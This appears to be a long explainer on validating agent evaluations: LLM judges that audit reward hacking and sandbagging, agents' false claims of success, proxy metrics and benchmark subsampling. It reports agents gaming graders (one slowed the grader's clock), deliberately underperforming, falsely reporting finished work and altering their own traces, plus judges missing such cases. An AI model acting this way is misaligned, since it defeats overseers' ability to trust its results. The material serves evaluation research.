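The cutoff partly determines what the label means. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, a suspicion score near 0 means honest work. A score of about 0.3 marks the first suspicious action, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more means the submitted work deliberately bypasses the grader. A cutoff of 0.8 would flag mainly agents that used a shortcut, while a cutoff of 0.2 would also flag those that only looked for one.

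If a "positive" is a run that contains the behavior, precision is the share of flagged runs that really contain it. The false-positive rate is the share of clean runs that the judge flags:

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN} $$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the judge's scores across all cutoffs. It is the probability that a random run with the behavior scores higher than a random clean run, with ties counting as half. If two runs with the behavior score 8 and 3 and two clean runs score 5 and 1, the run with the behavior scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

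AUROC doesn't depend on how common the behavior is, but precision does. Suppose the shop's agent falsely tells customers it has paid their refund in 200 of 10,000 conversations. That is 2%, about the rate of severe overselling that Zhang found in public coding sessions. A judge with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would catch 196 of the 200 but also flag 490 of the 9,800 clean conversations.

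$$\text{precision}=\frac{196}{196+490}\approx 0.29$$

The judge misses only four cases, but about seven in ten of its alarms are false. If the behavior occurred in 0.1% of conversations, it would raise about 500 false alarms to catch 10 real cases.

### The auditors that caught 98%

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent games its task or grader. They also raised three false alarms for every two real catches, so only 40% of their flags were correct. A judge that caught 98% of reward hacking and wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs would have the same precision if about 3% of runs contained reward hacking.

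In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test on MALT with two of the original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson kept the prompt close to METR's and added a second dataset of risky behavior in real use. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking in MALT and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms.

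The recall figures are probably higher than judges would achieve in real use. METR found its 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and running automated classifiers. People then confirmed each one. A hack that escaped all of these methods isn't among the 103, so missing it doesn't lower a judge's measured recall. The sandbagging examples are more artificial, because METR instructed a model to sabotage its tasks and then had another model delete any mention of the instruction from the first model's reasoning.

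METR's own best judge caught 87% of the reward hacking at the same false-positive rate. METR released only part of its collection, so the two studies may not have used the same runs. METR also noticed that judges sometimes missed obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program faster, slowed the clock the grader used. The judge, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, with the incorrect explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

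Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behavior is. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The shop's judge flagged 6.86% of conversations, which gives the correct estimate of 2% after adjusting for the judge's true error rates. If the evaluator wrongly assumed a false-positive rate of 4%, the estimate would be 3.0%, and if they assumed 6%, it would be 0.9%. For a rare behavior, even estimating the average requires a precise false-positive rate, measured on the same kind of traces.

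False positives can also lower an honest agent's benchmark score. Since August 2026, Artificial Analysis has given zero to Terminal-Bench attempts that it finds to be reward hacking (*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, 2026). If a judge with a 5% false-positive rate did the flagging, an honest agent that passed 60% of the tasks would score 57%.

### When an agent wrongly says it is done

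*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) examines false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task but the environment shows otherwise. It covers 1,879 runs from AppWorld and 9,876 from *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*.

| Setting | Failed runs | Share of failures that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
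| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These are shares of failures. The 616 false successes across *τ²-bench* make up about 6% of all runs. The AppWorld figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and covers only failed runs in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims, but one domain with 15 cases is too little evidence to establish that. The rate also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

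For *τ²-bench*, a program labeled the failed runs by searching the agent's closing message for phrases such as "has been processed". People checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. Some of the failures may still be grading errors, because *τ²-bench* predates the corrections in *τ³-Bench*. If the answer key was wrong, an agent that did the job and said so would count as a false success, and a judge that agreed with the agent would count as mistaken.

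Advani asked five models to judge whether the agent had completed its task, using several prompts. The highest AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when it didn't see the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the expected actions and grading criteria hardly helped.

The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the other four judges still scored only 0.52 to 0.55 with the closing message removed.

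The AppWorld result, a best AUROC of 0.54, is much weaker evidence against judges. The judges saw only a list of the agent's calls, and the test used 100 false successes and 100 failures that the agent had admitted. Since all 200 runs had failed, a perfect judge would have given every run the same verdict and scored 0.5. The test measured whether judges could guess in which runs the agent had admitted failure. Advani found that they tended to treat longer and more complex sequences of calls as a sign of success.

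### Would simple detectors work on new agents?

Advani also trained simple detectors that learn from word counts which words and two-word phrases go with false success. On tasks outside the training data, a detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on *τ²-bench* and 0.95 on AppWorld, where the "words" were the names of the agent's calls. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. On AppWorld, the detector had been trained on labeled examples of the distinction, which the judges had to guess.

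The paper also reports that a person who reviewed the most suspicious 10% of *τ²-bench* runs would find 72% of the false successes with the detector and 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair because the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test set and 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs in its set would find only 22% of the false successes. The detector still looks better on AUROC, which doesn't have this problem, but by much less than 72 to 13.

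Its performance depends on how far the new runs differ from the training data:

| Test on *τ²-bench* | AUROC of the word-based detectors |
|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.83–0.85 |
| A family of models left out of training | 0.90–0.91 |
| Trained on airline and tested on retail, or the reverse | 0.67–0.70 |
| Trained on 2024 models' runs in the original *τ-bench* | up to 0.73 |

The score for new models may be high partly because the omitted models attempted the same tasks as the others. For a new agent in a different business, 0.7 is a more realistic expectation. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one detector to 0.83 but made another worse.

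The detectors also rely on how agents phrase their claims, and that phrasing can change. Some of the strongest clues were "has been" and "successfully", which an honest agent might also write after a real refund. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 admitted failures as confident claims of success. This made all 50 false successes, but the detector changed its verdict to false success in only 10. Training an agent to avoid the detector's alarms might change its wording without reducing its false claims. Advani recommends using detectors only to choose which runs to check. The shop can better check a claimed refund by looking for the payment in its database.

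### Experts, rules and judges on web tasks

Many web tasks can't be scored by checking a single database entry. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, then compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own rules and 12 LLM judges. When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time (precision), but the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful (recall). The LLM judge with the highest precision, based on GPT-4o, was less precise than the rules, at 69.8%, but had a higher recall of 83.1%.

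On WebArena, this made the rules too strict for every agent and the judge too lenient:

| Agent's model | Success rate, experts | Success rate, rules | Success rate, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rule-based grader and the automated judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. An evaluator who trusted the two automated graders because they agreed would have chosen the wrong model.

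The judge often accepted the agent's account of its own work. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge credited it with a purchase. The experts also noted unnecessary actions that could have side effects. These were rare, which made the judges' flags less reliable. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged a side effect, it was wrong about 93% of the time.

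Judges have improved since 2025, but they can still be too trusting. In 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR spent about \$400,000 on AI analysis of some 1,300 transcripts and other files. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

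A judge may also need evidence from outside the trace. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw only the task, the trace and the reported outcome missed 65% of reward hacks and flagged 62.5% of clean runs. Random guessing would have done better, so missing information can't be the only cause. But a trace shows only what the agent tried. Evaluators need the grader's code to tell whether a trick could affect the grade, and the grader's records to tell whether it did. Agents can sometimes alter their own stored traces, so evaluators should keep records where agents can't reach them and, as Rein argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), treat the recording system as critical to security.

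### Who checks the judge?

If an agent needs a judge to check it, the judge seems to need checking too, and so does any judge that checks it. Adding judges doesn't solve this, because they can make the same mistake. *Aligning Autoresearch* describes how two models checked the hacks that researchers had planted in traces for HackBench, and people settled the models' disagreements. People didn't have to review cases that both models got wrong in the same way.

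Training a better judge brings back the problem of optimizing for a score instead of what it is meant to measure. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. Rewarding the stronger of two investigations worked better, but they also had to include models with no hidden problems to keep false alarms rare.

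Evaluators can end the regress by having people check a sample. The judge doesn't have to be perfect as long as evaluators know how often it errs on their own traces. People make mistakes too, and two of the experts in Lù and colleagues' study agreed on only 89.3% of the runs that both reviewed. Human labels still let evaluators estimate the judge's errors without relying on another model.

False alarms take far less work to measure than misses. In the shop's example, people can review a sample of the 686 flagged conversations and soon learn that most are false alarms. To find misses, they have to search the other 9,314. If they read 100 of those at random and find no false claims, the rest could still contain up to about 280 (at 95% confidence), more than the judge caught. To rule out more than 20, they would have to read over 1,200 without finding one.

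Planted cases can reduce this work, because the evaluator already knows which runs should be flagged. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes a proposal by Roth and colleagues to build opportunities for cheating into the test environment, so that code can verify whether an agent took them. That check doesn't have the error rate of an audit, but it covers only the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to build in.

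## How can evaluators check that a cheap metric may replace the full task?

Evaluators can check a judge by comparing its labels with people's labels. They can check a component metric in much the same way, by comparing it with completed tasks:

1. Name the decision that the metric will serve.
2. Measure the metric and task success on the same runs.
3. Test the relation separately across models, across tasks, and across repeated runs of one task.
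4. Change the component and see whether task success changes too.
5. Repeat the test when the models, scaffolds or tasks change.

### Name the decision

A developer may want to rank models, predict a success rate, detect when a new version performs worse, or find out why an agent fails. A metric can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks from their results on 100 inexpensive test items that don't require an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and their rank correlation with the real scores was 0.67. On GAIA, the average error was larger, at 5.8 points, but the rank correlation was higher, at 0.79. This is probably because the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified are close together, so a small error can reverse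 the order of two models. The SWE-bench Verified result is therefore better for someone who wants to predict a score, but worse for someone who wants to choose a model.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the ranking is of models or of complete agents. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliable each kind of ranking is on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard:

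$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{variance from lasting differences}}{\text{variance from lasting differences}+\text{variance from test conditions}}$$

Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents (a model in a particular scaffold) and 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability figures for models alone by at most 0.10, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tested the models in only two or three scaffolds.

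Developers are most tempted to use a cheap metric when checking for regressions, because small drops in task success take many runs to detect. A developer needs about 1,500 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 55%.

### Measure both on the same runs

Agents' results vary so much between runs that measuring a component metric and task success in separate runs can hide a real relation between them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 of 15 *τ-bench* retail tasks in one test and 13 in an identical rerun. If an evaluator takes the retrieval score from one test and the success rate from the other, chance differences will obscure the comparison. Recording both for every run also shows whether the agent issues the correct refund in the same runs in which it finds the right policy.

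Step accuracy has no live run to share, so the evaluator should at least keep the model, scaffold and tasks the same.

### Separate models, tasks and runs

| What varies | What stays the same | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| the model | tasks and scaffold | which model to use |
| the task | model and scaffold | which tasks to attempt or pass to a person |
| the run | model, scaffold and task | whether to stop or check a run in progress |

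Pooling these comparisons can make a metric look much better than it is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this for monitors that predict from an unfinished run whether it will fail. Published monitors often have an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94.

One agent attempted two tasks from the software project Django ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor could assign a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second, without using any data from the runs. Its AUROC over all 20 runs would be 0.90, but within either task it would be 0.50, the same as guessing, because all ten runs have the same score.

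The two results are related by

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

where $w$ is the share of compared pairs (one failed run and one successful run) in which both runs come from the same model and task. In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so the pooled score is $0.18\times0.50+0.82\times0.988\approx0.90$. On the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was below 0.07%, so a pooled AUROC contains almost no information about whether a monitor can tell a good run from a bad run of the same task.

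Task difficulty is also fairly easy to predict. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether agents would solve SWE-bench Verified tasks before the runs began, with an AUROC of 0.841. The predictor used the agent's known ability and features of the task, including its tests and reference solution. When the bug report was the only information about the task, the AUROC was 0.786, and the agent's average success rate alone gave 0.718. A monitor that reads the whole run and scores 0.84 may therefore be detecting only the difficulty of the task.

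Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early predictions of a run's success mostly reflected differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. On about 80,000 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, a predictor using the first five turns had an AUROC of 0.69 when tasks were pooled but only 0.54 within tasks (0.50 is chance). The within-task figure rose to 0.65 by turn 20, among the runs that lasted that long. On a second collection of runs, from a stronger model, it stayed near 0.50 throughout.

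Knowing which tasks are hard still helps developers decide where to spend money. With a budget of two million tokens, an agent that chose tasks by their cost and another model's success on them solved 162 of 500, while one that took the tasks in order solved 53. But developers can't use the same information to decide which run to stop.

The relation between a metric and success can reverse when evaluators compare different agents instead of runs of the same agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding runs in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. When the study compared different agents on the same task, those with longer runs were often more successful. A developer who penalized long runs because of the first result might choose a worse agent.

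### Six models are too few

Evaluators often have hundreds of tasks but only a handful of models, so a high rank correlation between two metrics can arise by chance. In the earlier comparison of six phone agents, the rank correlation between semi-online step accuracy and live success was 0.77. If the two rankings were unrelated, all 720 possible orders of the six models would be equally likely, and 37 of them (about 5%) would agree with the live ranking at least this well.

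$$\frac{37}{720}\approx 5.1\%$$

The usual test also counts the 37 orders that disagree equally strongly, which raises the probability to 10.3%. To reach the 5% level, the correlation would have to be at least 0.886 with six models, or 0.738 with eight. With only six models, this result is not enough to establish that step accuracy is a good guide to live success, though it doesn't show that it is a bad one.

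In one example, Hardy and colleagues compared their own ranking of seven models with one from BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark. The two rankings agreed on about 86% of pairs of models, with a 95% interval from 57%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 96%.

### Improve the part and see whether the whole improves

In an oracle substitution, the evaluator replaces one component's output with the correct answer and reruns the whole task. Supplying the right tools, as in the ToolRet study, or the right documents, as in the banking tasks, shows roughly how much a perfect retriever could add.

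The estimate can be too high because a correct answer may help the agent more than a perfect component would. An agent that receives exactly the four documents it needs doesn't have to work out that the other 694 are irrelevant. The estimate can also be too low, because a second fault may hide the benefit of repairing the first. Suppose a refund requires the right policy and the right tool call, and the agent gets each right half the time, independently. It then succeeds 25% of the time. Repairing either part raises this to 50%, and repairing both raises it to 100%, so the evaluator should also test substitutions in combination.

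Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did something similar with simulated monitors whose accuracy they could set. The monitor decided which runs to stop so that the agent could use the saved tokens elsewhere. On one collection, stopping runs helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. On another, even a perfect monitor did not help the agent solve more tasks at budgets of two to ten million tokens.

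A component swap is less artificial. The evaluator replaces a component with a better one that already exists, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much of the possible gain the new component delivers.

Without such experiments, evaluators can easily mistake a metric that predicts success on the full task for a good training target. About two thirds of the items that Song and colleagues selected to predict SWE-bench Verified involve images, although the benchmark consists of fixing bugs from text. Song and colleagues say the image items were chosen because they separate the leading models best. These items may be useful for ranking models, but training a model on visual puzzles probably wouldn't make it much better at fixing bugs.

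### When the surrogate improved and the patients did not

Medicine has long faced this problem with surrogate end points, which are measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as survival. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs tested suppressed the extra beats, but an interim analysis in 1989 found that more patients died on two of them, encainide and flecainide, than on a placebo. This part of the trial had 1,498 patients, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, and the researchers stopped it early.

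In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal criteria for a valid surrogate. The left column follows the summary of these criteria in *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, and the right column applies them to agents.

| Prentice's criterion | For an agent |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true outcome | The change to the agent affects task success |
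| The treatment affects the surrogate | The change affects the component metric |
| The true outcome depends on the surrogate | Task success depends on the metric |
| Given the surrogate, the true outcome doesn't depend on the treatment | Given the metric, task success doesn't depend on which version of the agent produced it |

The heart drugs failed the last criterion. They reduced the extra beats but also caused deaths in another way, so among patients with equally few extra beats, those taking the drugs were more likely to die.

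The criterion that task success depends on the metric applies directly to agents, and most published correlations test it. The two criteria about the effects of a change work better as requirements for the experiment. If all the versions an evaluator compares have the same task success, the comparison can't show whether the metric would detect a difference. But these two criteria needn't hold for every change, because a good metric should stay the same when a change doesn't affect task success.

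The last criterion is the most valuable and the hardest to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* considers Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Most changes to an agent affect more than one part of it, so few metrics would pass a strict test. Evaluators can still use the criterion to find metrics that fail, by comparing the success rates of the old and new versions among runs with the same score. Yang and colleagues' example, in which the matching score doubled while task success fell, would fail. This comparison is easier with agents than with patients, because an evaluator can run both versions on the same task many times.

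In medicine, a surrogate marker that is valid for one treatment may be invalid for another. Similarly, a retrieval score that tracks an agent's task success when the search method changes may not track it when the prompt changes, so evaluators need to test the score separately for each kind of change.

### Running fewer tasks

Evaluators can also save money by running full tasks from only part of a benchmark. *Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) estimates that testing Claude Opus 4.8 on all 480 tasks of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, costs about \$10,900. The paper's method selects 20 tasks and predicts the full score from the outcomes of those tasks and six features of the traces. The features include the number of steps, the share of tool calls that failed, and whether the agent checked its changes. The table shows the average prediction error, in percentage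 points, for agents that weren't used to fit the method.

| Benchmark | Tasks in full benchmark | Outcomes only | Outcomes and traces | Traces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn | 800 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| *τ²-bench* | 114 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 14.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 50.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 10.4 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

For an agent that passes half of a large benchmark, the pass rate on 20 random tasks would be off by about 9 points on average, so the method is a real improvement. Most of it comes from the outcomes. The traces reduce the error by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, and they are a poor substitute for the outcomes. (The 50.1 is so bad that the trace-only predictor must have malfunctioned. Always guessing 50% could never be off by more than 50 points.)

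The test was also fairly easy for the method. The 36 agents on SWE-bench Verified were 12 models, each run in three scaffolds, so a model in the test group had probably appeared in the training group with another scaffold.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, which keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. Tasks that all agents pass or all agents fail can't help rank them. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. For agents with a scaffold that wasn't used to select the tasks, rankings on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.93 with rankings on the full benchmark. Predicted scores were less reliable than the rankings. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, they explained 90% of the variance in full scores when only the agent was new, but 65% when the scaffold was new too.

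These correlations are somewhat inflated because the selected tasks also count toward the full score, so a lucky pass on one of them raises both scores. Here the evaluator should make an exception to the rule about using the same runs and compare the reduced score with a separate run of the full benchmark.

### Repeat the test after a change

The more closely a method fits past models, the more accuracy it may lose when new models behave differently. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested several ways of choosing questions for ordinary language-model benchmarks. All but one did worse than a plain random sample when the new models differed from those used to choose the questions.

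A new scaffold can matter as much as a new model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o completed 10 of the 15 retail tasks in its best scaffold and 6 in its worst. Some of this gap may be chance, since an identical rerun of another agent changed its result by two tasks. However, all three models tested did worst in the same scaffold.

Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. A large jump in capability should also trigger a full run, because tasks that used to separate agents may have become easy for all of them.

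### What to publish beside a score

Readers can't judge whether an old validation still applies unless they know what the evaluator ran. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) describes an afternoon spent trying to find out why two reports gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports had used different scaffolds, and one scaffold had since changed.

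They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of information, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each:

- the benchmark's version, the subset of tasks and the version of the grader
- the scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact software environment
- the model, its settings, the number of attempts and the date
- the cost in tokens, time or money
- the number of failures of each type

The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 for disclosure, and the four papers on older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the software environment precisely enough to recreate it. The averages are rough because a single auditor did the scoring and some of the papers predate modern scaffolds. The scores measure only disclosure, so a bad experiment can score well if it is well documented.

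A report on a proxy also needs to state the decision the proxy serves, the number of models, tasks and repeated runs in its validation, the results at each level, and the effect of any substitution. Ndzomga also asks for a single file with one row for each pair of agent and task. If that file had a separate row for every repeated run and included the proxy's score in each row, other researchers could check how the proxy relates to success on the full task.

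### Testing the refund agent's search tool

Suppose the shop wants to approve new versions of its policy search based on completeness at 5, which measures whether the first five results include every needed page. It runs the current agent ten times on each of 40 refund tasks and records both the search results and the final state of the database.

| Refund tasks | Search results | Runs | Correct refunds |
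|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | complete | 180 | 162 (90%) |
| Simple | incomplete | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Complicated | complete | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Complicated | incomplete | 140 | 42 (30%) |

Overall, the agent succeeds in 77.5% of runs with complete results and 37.5% of the others. Most of this 40-point gap comes from the difficulty of the tasks, since the gap is zero for simple refunds and 10 points for complicated ones. Completeness is therefore a weaker proxy for success than it appears from the overall gap. The shop should next compare runs of the same task, because even the complicated refunds may differ in difficulty.

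The shop then supplies every needed page by hand. Task success rises from 61.5% to 65%, less than the 77.5% expected from the pooled figures. Finally, the shop swaps in a new search tool that returns much longer pages. Completeness rises from 60% to 75%, but task success falls to 50% because the agent applies the wrong rule more often. The shop would have released this worse version if it had judged by completeness alone.

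It can still use completeness to detect a broken search tool quickly and to help diagnose why a particular refund failed. Before it releases a new search tool, model or prompt, it still has to run the refunds. If it reports the 75% to its managers, it should report the 50% as well.
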